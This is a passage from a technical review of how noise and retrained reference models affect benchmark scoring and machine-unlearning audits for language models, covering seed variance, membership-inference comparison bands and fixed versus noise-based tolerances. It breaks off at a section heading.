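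Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. As the researchers point out, two scores near 76 and one near 69 also look more like a training procedure that occasionally goes wrong than like ordinary scatter. Part of the drop may be due to format, since 41% of the answers from the bad run lacked the line used for scoring. Other measurements on the same three models hardly changed. The median length of the reasoning, for example, was 132, 148 and 152 words. Evaluators therefore have to measure a separate noise floor for each score they report.

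Wang warns against using variation between training seeds as the statistical standard. If seeds made no real difference, about 5% of model pairs differing only in seed would show a significant difference at the 5% level. The share was higher on the question-answering test NQ and lower on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For comparing two particular models, a noise floor based on seeds would be too high on NQ, and real differences between them could pass as noise. On HellaSwag it would be too low, because it would leave out uncertainty due to the questions.

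Which noise belongs in the floor depends on the claim. Suppose a developer releases the seed-43 model, which often fails to finish its answers as requested. Its users have to use that model, even if another seed would have done better. For a claim about this one checkpoint, Wang is right that the floor should cover only variation from the questions and the answers. Adding the variation between training runs would hide a real defect.

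Suppose a researcher tests recipe A with seed 42 and recipe B with seed 43. Even if the two recipes are identical, B will look 7.5 points worse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos are right that the noise floor must include the variation between training runs when a claim is about a method that other people will run again. "This edited model still knows chemistry" is a claim about one model. To claim that "this unlearning method preserves chemistry", a researcher needs several runs of the method, with different seeds and different facts or records to remove.

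Adding questions does little to reduce the variation between trainings. If ±3.4 points is a 95% margin, the standard error from the questions is about 1.7 points, and combining it with the 4.4 points between trainings gives 4.7 for a single run. Four times as many questions would lower this only to 4.5, whereas averaging four trainings tested on the original questions would lower it to 2.8. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that a comparison of two recipes would need about 11 trainings of each to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Neither was within their budget. They did find one reliable difference between recipes, of 6.9 points, estimated from 15 separately trained models. It is smaller than the 7.7-point range, but an average over many trainings is much more precise than a single run.

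### Neighbouring checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Because repeated training is expensive, *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a model's score varies between checkpoints saved near the end of a single run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points.

The researchers trained 20 models of this size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They compared how much scores varied between these models with how much they varied over the final checkpoints of one run. Across benchmarks, the final-checkpoint noise correlated strongly with the noise from starting weights (R² of 0.82), from data order (0.86) and over the whole run (0.95). The researchers adopted final-checkpoint noise as their measure because it needs no extra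 training.

A high correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but not whether the two kinds of noise are the same size. A substitute that was always half the true value would correlate perfectly. Evaluators who want to set a threshold this way still need to repeat the training a few times to find the ratio between the two. Checkpoints from one run also share almost all of their history, so they are unlikely to reveal an occasional bad run like seed 43. In an unlearning run, late checkpoints may differ because the unlearning is still taking effect, so the estimate should come from the original training.

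Neighbouring checkpoints answer the same questions, so the variation between their scores also leaves out data noise. Wang raises this objection to judging significance from a training curve, but accepts the practice when prediction noise dominates. In that case, averaging over checkpoints can make a comparison more sensitive. For two training runs compared on SWE-bench Verified, averaging the answers over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. The averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint.

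### Why a floor does not carry over to another model

*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured its noise floor before comparing any models. Its benchmark has 1,586 images in which something, such as a reflection or a printed number, suggests a wrong count. Six models answered three versions of each question: a plain one, one with a hint about how to count, and one set in a longer scenario. Each model answered every version three times. The standard deviation between repeats, pooled over the 18 combinations of model and version, was 0.70 points. The paper therefore requires a difference of at least 1.93 points between two single runs (1.96 × √2 × the unrounded standard deviation) and describes smaller differences as flat.

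The repeats used the same images, so the 1.93 points include only prediction noise. GPT-6 Astra scored 43% on the plain questions. At that score, drawing 1,586 new images of the same kind would add a standard error of about 1.1 points, which rerunning the same images doesn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues report that the noisiest combination varied thirteen times as much as the quietest, but the standard deviations in their table imply a ratio of about thirty, from 0.04 points for GPT-6 Astra on the scenario questions to 1.26 for Kimi K3 on the plain ones. Much of this difference is probably due to chance. With only three runs per combination, the largest estimated standard deviation would typically be about nine times the smallest even if all 18 combinations had the same true noise.

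Pooling each model's three versions gives steadier figures, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 1.1 for Kimi K3. The corresponding minimum gaps are 1.2 and 3.0 points. If those figures are right, a common threshold of 1.93 points would exclude some real differences for GPT-6 Astra and let through some noise for Kimi K3.

The size of the floor also depends on the test and on what evaluators repeat. Each range below comes from three runs.

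| What the researchers repeated | Model | Test | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DecoyCount, plain questions | 0.6 points |
| Answering | Kimi K3 | DecoyCount, plain questions | 2.5 points |
| Answering, 32 answers per problem | Qwen3-4B, untouched | AMC 2023 | 1.5 points |
| Answering, 32 answers per problem | Qwen3-4B, after training | AMC 2023 | 0.4 points |
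| Training | Qwen3-4B | AMC 2023 | 0.7 points |
| Training | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 3.6 points |
| Training | Qwen3.6-35B | Greek reasoning | 7.7 points |

These ranges are all imprecise, but together they are a good reason not to use a noise floor measured on another model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that they measured their floor on one Qwen configuration and only assume that it holds for other model families. The smallest shift that Kaplan's drift test could detect also differed between models.

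Prediction noise depends on how many questions a model answers correctly only some of the time. Those questions differ between models, and an intervention can change them. In the study by Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC scores varied less between reruns after training than before, but AIME scores varied more. Evaluators should therefore rerun the edited model as well as the original.

### What remains under greedy decoding

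Greedy decoding makes reruns agree almost completely but leaves most of the uncertainty about the score. Wang compared sampling temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but total noise was similar.

When a model answers each right-or-wrong question once, the total variance of its score depends only on its accuracy. Lowering the temperature without changing accuracy therefore only turns prediction noise into data noise, the effect Miller warns about. For differences between models, this pattern is an empirical finding, and Wang notes an exception at low temperature when models write out their reasoning.

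Greedy reruns can also disagree because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can change with the hardware or, as in the neuron-circuit study described earlier, with the batch size. The most probable token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from the changed text. This is more likely to happen in long answers.

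It is less clear how much this moves benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues state that their repeats measure variation from sampling, not from the implementation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute their whole spread to training because decoding was greedy, which assumes that two greedy runs of one checkpoint would agree. Evaluators can check that assumption by scoring the stored model at two batch sizes and counting the answers that change.

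### Why a test near chance looks quiet

Near-ties are much more common on some tests than on others. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studied 410-million-parameter models pretrained with eight different seeds, using ten checkpoints from each. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question was the option to which it gave the highest probability per character. When the models were right, the correct option's median lead over the next-best option was 0.003 nats per character on HellaSwag and 0.404 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. HellaSwag's wrong endings were chosen to look plausible to a model, so a small change in the weights can reverse many answers.

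The table gives the median across the questions in each test. The last column is the standard deviation between seeds divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers to a question.

| Test | Correct answers | Standard deviation between seeds | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51% | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| PIQA | 59% | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| ARC Challenge | 31% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
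| MathQA | 24% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| MMLU | 16% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 15% | 0.07 | 0.20 |

MMLU looks far more stable than HellaSwag, with a raw figure nearly three quarters lower, partly because these small models are close to guessing on MMLU. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end, so scores near chance vary less. The correction removes this effect, which is modest, since √(p(1 − p)) is only about a quarter lower at 16% correct than at 50%.

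Most of the stability therefore has another cause. Models trained with different seeds gave nearly the same answers on MMLU, whether right or wrong, and Haupt and colleagues call those answers essentially deterministic at this scale. They could not tell whether larger models would be more or less sensitive to the seed. The unstable answers on HellaSwag need not change the overall score much, since gains and losses can cancel. That would fit Wang's finding that few pairs of seeds differed significantly on that benchmark.

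A retention test is a poor measure of lost skill when the unedited model scores near chance, even if its scores vary little between runs, because they have little room to fall. Suppose an unedited model scores 27% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. If an edit destroyed the skill completely, the score would fall by about 2 points. The 500-question test from the last section can reliably detect only drops of 3.5 points or more, so it would probably miss the loss. If just 2% of answers flipped between runs instead of 10%, the smallest detectable drop would be 1.6 points, which is still most of the possible 2-point drop. A forgetting test has the same weakness, since a model that was already guessing will seem to have forgotten the skill regardless of what the intervention did.

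Noise therefore has to be compared with the size of the change that a test could show. Heineman and colleagues found something similar when they used small models to predict which of two large models would score higher on a benchmark. The ratio of the benchmark's signal (the spread of scores between models) to its noise was a better guide to whether the prediction would hold, with an R² of 0.63, than signal or noise alone, neither of which was a good guide. For a retention test, the equivalent is to compare the unedited model's margin above chance with the noise floor.

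## Using retrained models to decide whether a forgetting test may be used

Rerunning or retraining an untouched model shows how much its score varies, but not what score it should get after forgetting something. Evaluators can get that score from a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. If a test for that data's influence fails the reference, the test is faulty, because the reference never trained on the data.

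Evaluators can check a forgetting test on retrained models before they try any unlearning method. Some audits would fail this check. Chen (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that prompts made of optimised numbers instead of words could make a model output a passage whether or not the passage was in its training data.

### TOFU's comparison with a retrained model

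*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an early unlearning benchmark for language models, used a retrained model as its standard. The researchers fine-tuned models on 4,000 question-answer pairs generated by GPT-4, with 20 pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. An unlearning method has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the authors are invented, models can learn the facts about them only from fine-tuning, so a retrained reference requires just one more fine-tuning run.

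For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a "truth ratio", which is the model's average probability for five wrong answers divided by its probability for a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is called "forget quality", and a high value means the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected no difference.

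*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, but forget quality is a p-value, and a high p-value can also come from having too little data. By the formula in *TOFU*, the gap has to exceed about 0.30 to be significant with 40 questions (2 authors), but only 0.096 with 400 (20 authors). A model that had unlearned nothing got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set and 0.0005 on the smallest. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because it was highly sensitive and often gave very low values.

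Maini and colleagues checked their test on models whose training data they knew. Models retrained on different shares of the data did not differ significantly from one another on the forgotten questions, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. The base model got p-values of 0.165 on the smallest forget set, 0.030 on the middle one and 0.003 on the largest. The paper describes it as indistinguishable from the retrained models, but under the 0.05 rule it fails two of the three tests, even though it never trained on any of the invented authors.

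The test is not wrong here, because the base model has not learned the remaining authors or the style of the answers either, so it does differ from a retrained model. But a low forget quality shows only that a model differs from one trained on the remaining data, not that it still retains the deleted facts.

### Admitting a comparison population

Evaluators usually report membership inference results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from another. They often compare forget records with unseen records and take an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. This works only if a model trained on neither group would give both similar scores.

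Gulati and Wunder tested that assumption on two collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of research papers) and BookMIA (passages from books), with two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each of three random seeds, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on only 800 of them. The other 200 were the forget set. The comparison group was 300 records that neither version had trained on. Each record's score was its loss under the fine-tuned model divided by its loss under the base model, which adjusts for texts that are hard for any model to predict.

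The audit admits a comparison group only if the retrained models' average AUC over the three seeds lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Corpus | Model | AUC after retraining (mean ± standard deviation) | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.474 ± 0.003 | Yes |
| ArxivMIA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.473 ± 0.027 | Yes |
| BookMIA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.122 ± 0.016 | No |
| BookMIA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.257 ± 0.023 | No |

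An AUC of 0.122 means that one group scored higher in about 88% of pairs, although the model had trained on neither. On BookMIA, the test would therefore have failed even a perfect deletion. Gulati and Wunder rejected the comparison as a way to judge unlearning methods.

The choice of comparison records probably caused the problem. Both benchmarks label texts by whether a base model is likely to have seen them in pretraining. The forget and retained records came from the texts labelled seen, and the comparison records from those labelled unseen. In BookMIA, the seen and unseen groups contain different kinds of books, so the AUC reflected that difference as well as any effect of fine-tuning.

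To check this explanation, Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records for Qwen with 300 unused ones from the same pool as the forget set. The retrained models' AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. The models, forget records and scoring rule stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the populations were mismatched. But they devised the repair after seeing the failure, and they did not try it on Llama, whose AUC was even further from 0.5. The study also cannot show that books are harder to audit than abstracts, because the two corpora differ in length as well as content. Every scored BookMIA text reached the 512-token limit, and almost no ArxivMIA text did.

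A check on the base model alone had missed the fault. Before fine-tuning, the AUC between the two groups was about 0.460 on BookMIA and 0.463 on ArxivMIA, both inside the band. The groups became distinguishable only after the model had trained on the 800 retained records, probably because training on some books from a pool also improves predictions for other books from that pool. The audit's own score could not have revealed the fault on the base model either, because there it divides each record's loss by itself and equals 1 for every record. The reported base-model figures must therefore come from a different score.

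In this study, "forgotten by construction" means only that retraining removes the influence of the added fine-tuning. The forget records are labeled as probably seen in pretraining, so the base models may already have known them.

### Why not measure from the retrained model's score?

If a retrained model scores 0.257, evaluators could use 0.257 as the target. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) takes this approach with PrivLeak, which compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of a retrained one. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, warn that merely shifting the scale so that retraining scores 0.5 leads to pathological results. Moving the target also does not make the remaining comparison any more informative about deletion when the difference between books already determines 88% of the pairs, as in the BookMIA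 figures.

Tu and colleagues instead swap the roles of the two groups. They draw a forget set and a comparison set of equal size at random from one pool, train on the forget set, unlearn it, and measure how well the attack tells the two sets apart. They then repeat the procedure with the sets swapped and average the results. If some records look like training data for unrelated reasons, this raises one result and lowers the other by the same amount. A retrained model has trained on neither set, so its average is exactly zero for any attack.

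In experiments with image classifiers, several approximate methods scored slightly better than retraining on the ordinary AUC in one setting. On the paper's own measure, where a perfect score is 1, retraining scored at least 0.99 in every setting.

Random assignment from one pool would also have avoided the BookMIA mismatch. Outside an experiment, however, people decide for themselves whether to request deletion, so the records of those who do may differ from the rest of the pool. Evaluators would then still need a retrained model to check whether the comparison is fair.

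Without a retrained model for comparison, it can be unclear even whether a score should rise or fall. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a scale on which a higher AUC means that the forget records look more like records the model never saw, and its best method reaches 0.637. Unless a retrained model provides a target, there is no natural point at which this score is high enough. The paper treats membership inference as supplementary evidence because the result depends on how evaluators construct the two groups of records.

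### How often the band rejects a perfect deletion

After admitting a comparison group, Gulati and Wunder apply the same 0.45 to 0.55 band to each unlearned model. They describe the band as an engineering tolerance fixed before the confirmatory runs, not a statistical test of equivalence, but its false failure rate can still be estimated.

When nothing separates two groups of m and n records, the standard error of the AUC is

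√((m + n + 1)/(12mn))

With 200 forget records and 300 comparison records, the standard error is 0.026. The band extends 0.05, or 1.9 standard errors, on either side of its centre, so a model with the forget records perfectly deleted would fall outside it about 6% of the time. Under the audit's rules, a method passes only if all three seeds pass. If the seeds are independent, a perfect method would miss a pass about 16% of the time on this criterion alone, though the verdict would almost always be "inconclusive" rather than "fail".

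That calculation assumes a true value of 0.5. If the true value for ArxivMIA is closer to the measured 0.474, a model that behaves exactly like the retrained ones would fall outside the band about 18% of the time, and the chance of missing a pass would rise to about 45%. Centring the band on the retrained models' average would reduce both rates but bring back the problem of shifted targets. More records would help wherever the band is centred. Four times as many in each group would halve the standard error and reduce the 18% to about 3%.

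The admission decision is more reliable than a single verdict because it averages three models, which lowers the standard error to about 0.015 if they are independent. A fair comparison would then almost never be rejected. It is harder to confirm that an admitted comparison is fair. The 90% interval around 0.474 runs from 0.449 to 0.499, so an equivalence test with the same tolerance would narrowly fail to confirm fairness.

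The admission rule checks only that retrained models score inside the band, so a test that gave every model 0.5 would pass. Evaluators also need to confirm that the original model, which was trained on the records, scores outside the band.

Even an AUC of exactly 0.5 describes the records only on average. If an attack identifies 10 of the 200 forget records with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, the AUC is 0.525, well inside the band. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attacks especially vulnerable individual records and argues that average scores understate what leaks. Its attack detected up to 54% of the chosen seven-word sequences that a small GPT-2 model had unlearned by gradient ascent, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other sequences.

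### Movement without deletion

An unlearned model's loss on the forget records should rise towards that of the retrained model. But loss can also rise because of ordinary training randomness or because the owner has updated the model with new data. Gulati and Wunder measure the rise on a scale that makes these causes comparable. Let L(P) be a model's loss on a set of records P, and let F be the forget set. The targeted shift is

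[L_unlearned(P) − L_original(P)] / [L_retrained(F) − L_original(F)]

A shift of 0 on the forget records means that their loss has not moved, and a shift of 1 means that it has moved as far as retraining would move it. Suppose the loss on the forget records is 2.0 in the original model, 2.4 after retraining and 2.3 after unlearning. The shift is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the loss on the retained records rises by 0.06, their shift is 0.06/0.4, or 0.15. The audit requires a shift of at least 0.50 on the forget records and no more than 0.20 in either direction on the retained records, so this hypothetical model would pass.

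The researchers ran four controls to show how the scale behaves.

| Control | Were the forget records removed? | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null refit | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update with 200 new records | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retraining | Yes | 1 by definition | 1 by definition |
| Retraining, then routine update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

The null refits stayed close to zero, with a standard deviation of less than 0.02 across seeds, so training randomness hardly changed the average loss. The routine update on ArxivMIA deleted nothing, yet it produced 13% of the effect of retraining. An auditor who knew only the noise from retraining would see a clear rise when comparing the model before and after such an update, and could mistake it for partial deletion. The threshold of 0.50 is well above this level.

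The last control affects the reference itself, because an update moved the retrained model toward the original model by 5% to 9% of the full scale. So if a company deletes records and then updates its model, the fairest reference is a retrained model given the same update.

The scale is also flawed because the two models were trained for different numbers of steps. Gulati and Wunder gave both six passes through the data, but the retrained model had fewer records, so it took 150 optimisation steps, compared with 186 for the original. This shorter training may explain part of its higher loss on the forget records, in which case a shift of 1 means slightly more than the effect of deletion. The researchers list retraining with matched steps among the priorities for further work.

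### One verdict from three tests

A single model has to fall within the membership band, stay within the targeted-shift limits and pass a utility test. Averages across seeds don't count. The utility test allows perplexity to rise by at most 10% on both the retained records and held-out text. Runs that become numerically unstable fail automatically.

The retrained models met all the conditions on ArxivMIA with Llama for all three seeds, so the joint standard is achievable. However, three passes are also compatible with a false failure rate as high as 63%.

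Gulati and Wunder then applied the audit to three families of unlearning methods. One alternates between raising the loss on forget records and lowering it on retained records. NPO-RT limits how strongly the forget records can change the model, and SCRUB trains it to copy the original model only on the retained data. No tested configuration passed on ArxivMIA with Llama. Weak settings of the alternating method changed the model too little, and strong settings damaged it. The tests used only small models and QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, so they do not show that the methods would fail with other settings, models or forms of training.

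Badly damaged models would have passed if membership inference had been the only test. At the four strengths mentioned earlier, the alternating method seemed to succeed by average AUC, but it multiplied perplexity on retained text by between about 13 and 49 million. On the repaired BookMIA comparison, an aggressive setting reached an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained models' 0.523, but it failed the utility test with all three seeds and collapsed with two of them.

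Averaging across seeds can also hide failure. At one gentler strength, the three seeds' average shift and average perplexity both met the limits, but only one of the three models met both limits itself, and none passed the membership test.

Someone who has the model from before and after a deletion can detect it even when the deletion is complete. In a separate experiment, Gulati and Wunder used the change in each record's loss to identify which records had been removed by retraining. This detector and one other reached AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999. With one deleted record for every 100 others, however, the projected share of correct flags was only 37% to 79%, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags when true cases are rare, as in the earlier retention example.

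### When retraining leaves the answer predictable

Some forgetting tests require a model to become worse at predicting the deleted item, but retraining without that item may not have this effect. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) defines the "deletion floor" as the expected error on a deleted record after retraining without it. The paper covers models that predict numerical properties of materials, where a database often holds many close relatives of the same crystal.

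A low floor is easy to explain when the training data still contains a record similar to the deleted one. The retrained model's error on the deleted record is at most the sum of its error on the similar record, the difference between its predictions for the two records, and the difference between their true values. If all three are small, the model predicts the deleted record well without having trained on it.

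In simulated data, the researchers deleted one member of a family of related records and retrained the model. When no relative remained, the median squared error on the deleted record was 0.326 times the original model's average error on test data. It fell to 0.041 with one relative left and 0.020 with fifteen. Each setting used 300 datasets. The datasets also grew with family size, but isolated records kept higher errors throughout, which supports attributing the drop to the relatives.

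The researchers also analysed 44,344 real crystal structures and tested 200 deletion requests one at a time. The table gives medians from one of their models.

| Model | Error on the deleted record, relative to retraining | Error on test data, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Original, nothing deleted | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.081 | 1.083 |

A test that rewarded high error would favor gradient ascent, which overshot the reference threefold and made the model worse in general. A test that required a close match to retraining could pass the original model, which was only 7% away. For many of these records, evaluators could hardly tell a successful deletion from no deletion from the error alone. Polat and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results for the original model and how far each prediction moved.

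They also prove that deliberately raising the error conflicts with imitating a retrained model. Suppose that, of unlearning and retraining, neither makes any outcome more than e^ε times as likely as the other does. Then the expected error after unlearning can be at most e^ε times the floor. On an error scale from 0 to 1, raising the expected error from a floor of 0.1 to 0.5 requires ε to be at least ln 5, or about 1.6.

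A similar effect occurs in text, although the experiments did not use language models. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these remained in the training data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting.

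When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. The floor therefore depends on what counts as a copy of the deleted text, and evaluators have to decide this before they train the reference model. If the deletion request covers only exact copies, a test that fails any model that can complete a deleted passage would be wrong for two passages in five. The next section examines the separate problem of retrained models that cannot meet a fixed score threshold.

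### The cost of retraining

The usual objection to using retrained models is that unlearning exists because retraining is too expensive. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) says that evaluation would be trivial with an exactly retrained model, but that producing one costs too much for large language models. Maini and colleagues make a related point about how many models are needed, since a competition on image models had called for more than 500 trained copies.

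Gulati and Wunder reply that evaluators need to retrain only for a limited set of cases to validate the test, not for every deletion request, and can then use the test on cheaper methods. If the company can afford to retrain for a particular request, it can deploy the retrained model. An evaluator who cannot afford even a representative set of retraining runs has to accept weaker evidence.

The objection that retraining takes too much compute is weak for fine-tuned models. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), retraining on 3,000 retained questions took 14.7 GPU-hours per run, compared with 18.0 for the paper's own unlearning method. The objection is stronger for pretraining data, although evaluators can spread the compute across experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines many experiments in one pretraining run, including a repeat of the passage-deletion study on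 a one-billion-parameter model. A shared run could serve as the reference for several deletions at once, but it would give only one sample of the random variation between training runs.

The reply also holds only if the validated cases resemble later requests. The comparison passed the same procedure on ArxivMIA but failed it on BookMIA with both models, so a result from one kind of text is weak evidence for another. A company that validates its audit on customer emails would need new retraining runs before using it on medical notes.

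## When the retrained model fails the threshold

On BookMIA, the retrained models failed because the audit compared two different kinds of books. A retrained model can also fail a fair comparison if no good model can meet the threshold. Yang and Yeung found this fault in one of their own standards.

The researchers taught eight invented facts to nine open language models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each model. An unlearning method later had to remove four of the facts and leave the other four. The researchers call the model that has learned all eight facts the injected model. Its retrained reference went through the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. Each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, or cells, has its own injected model and reference.

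The retained facts keep the task from being trivial. Restoring the base model would remove the other four perfectly, but it would also lose the retained facts, on which the base model's error was 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the reference. The researchers made 820 candidates from the injected models, using five kinds of unlearning method at several strengths.

### A standard that the reference met once

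A candidate had to pass three tests. One of them, the forget screen, is the rank test described earlier. A candidate fails it if the forgotten facts, in new wordings, are clearly easier for it to predict than invented facts it never learned.

The retain threshold allows an error of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct answer.

The round-trip test checks whether unlearning had side effects. The evaluator teaches the candidate the four forgotten facts again, for 75 to 80 training steps, and compares the result with the injected model. If unlearning removed only those facts, relearning them should bring back the injected model, whereas any other damage should remain. The comparison uses KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. The divergences on the retained facts and on ordinary Wikipedia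 text may total at most 0.5 nats.

The retrained reference passed all three tests in only 1 of the 45 cells. It passed the screen in 43, the retain threshold in 11 and the round-trip test in 7. As a test of correct unlearning, the standard therefore had a false failure rate of 98%. With a rate that high, the fact that only 3 of the 820 candidates passed all three tests is weak evidence that unlearning almost never works.

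The injected model met the retain threshold in only 4 cells. Its median error was 1.20 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 30%. In the worst cell, the error was 4.45 nats, equivalent to about 1%, so that model had barely learned the facts. A retention test should measure what unlearning removed, so its baseline has to be the injected model's score, even when that score is poor.

The round-trip threshold was too strict for a different reason. When the researchers trained the injected model further on facts it already knew, it moved more than 0.5 nats from its starting point in 31 cells, with a median of 0.92. The distance grew with longer training. After 15 steps, three of the five families stayed below 0.5, but OLMo-2 was between 1.4 and 2.1 at every length tested. The test mostly measured drift that any model would show after the same training.

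The result of 3 in 820 therefore reflects the standard, but it does not show that the candidates were acceptable. The screen, the only test that the reference reliably passed, still excluded 498 of them.

### Tolerances from repeated retraining

Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed thresholds with limits based on the reference and the injected model. They chose one cell in each family and built its reference three times. They measured how far apart the repeats were on each fact and took the 90th percentile of those gaps as the family's tolerance, δ. δ ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with a median of 0.93. They also used the spread between repeats to set a smaller safety margin, ε, for the retain and round-trip measurements.

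Under the new rules, a candidate must still pass the screen, and it must also meet three limits:

- Its median error on the forgotten facts, relative to the base model, is within δ of the reference's.
- Its error on the retained facts exceeds the injected model's by at most δ − ε.
- Its round-trip divergence exceeds the injected model's own drift by at most δ − ε.

Suppose δ is 0.93, ε is 0.20, and the injected model has the median values above. The retain limit then rises from 0.5 to 1.93 nats (1.20 + 0.73), and the round-trip limit rises from 0.5 to 1.65 nats (0.92 + 0.73), where 0.73 is δ − ε. A further rule excludes candidates that predict the retained facts better than the injected model by more than the noise, since a method can overtrain on those facts.

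The new standard certified 38 candidates in 15 cells. It certified none in the other 30, where the method reports "uncertified" instead of naming the least bad candidate. In the 15 cells, the chosen candidate was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on reworded forgotten facts. Choosing the candidate closest to the reference on the wordings used in training gave 5.17 nats. The researchers point out that the 0.80 figure is partly circular, because the rules select for closeness on that measure.

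The tolerance is also looser than it sounds, because it describes the gap for a single fact, but the first limit applies it to the median of four facts. That median varies less than a single fact unless all four move together. The other two limits use the same δ, although it comes from a different measurement.

### Why more noise makes the test easier to pass

Of the 38 certified candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, whose tolerance of 2.92 nats was the largest. When the researchers applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only 4 candidates in 4 cells remained.

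With a tolerance of 2.92 nats, a candidate can assign a forgotten answer about 19 times the probability that the reference assigns it. With a tolerance of 0.82 nats, the factor is 2.3. The candidates described at the start of this report, which looked adequate but still retained facts when they were reworded, were on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned. The Qwen family's limit on distance from the reference would allow a gap of that size, so only the screen could detect it.

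The tolerance δ should be the largest difference that does not matter, but variation between retrainings shows only how small a difference evaluators can attribute to unlearning. When δ is set from this variation, erratic retraining increases it, and a candidate with more leftover knowledge can pass. A developer could therefore benefit from a less stable training procedure.

The strict tolerance does not solve this for Qwen. If valid retrainings often differ by more than 0.82 nats, many of them would fail too. When the noise exceeds the largest harmless difference, a test of a single model is inconclusive. Comparing the candidate with the average of many references helps only a little, because the candidate has its own training noise. If the candidate and each reference have the same standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ with one reference, and averaging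 more references can't reduce it below σ.

The Qwen family's true noise level is also uncertain. If each tolerance came from one quantity measured three times, the largest of five would typically be almost four times the smallest even if all families were equally noisy, and the observed ratio is 3.6. Pooling several facts makes the estimates steadier only if the facts do not all shift together. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that three repeats leave the tolerances uncertain.

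A claim about a method can average over many trained models, although this may take a great many. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and unlearned each one ten times. With I trained models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)/I

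Many studies train one model and repeat only the unlearning, so they don't measure σ²_train. For one method that always gives the same result from the same starting model, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across training seeds. Estimating that method's average accuracy to within one point would take around 1,750 trained models, compared with 12 for another method. Scores usually varied more across training seeds after unlearning than across retrained references, so measuring noise only on the references can understate how much a method's results vary.

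Evaluators can still use noise to help set a tolerance if they justify the size of the tolerance separately. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) fixed its tolerance in advance at about the standard deviation between seeds, 3 to 4 percentage points on the image dataset CIFAR-10. It also argues that a difference of that size would be too small to matter to an attacker, which is the justification an equivalence claim needs.

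The exact tolerance matters less when a model is far outside the noise. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), the internal signals of retrained models had a mean similarity to each other of 0.800, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Several unlearned models had almost no accuracy left on the forgotten data, but their similarity to the retrained models was substantially below 0.800.

### How often the screen was wrong

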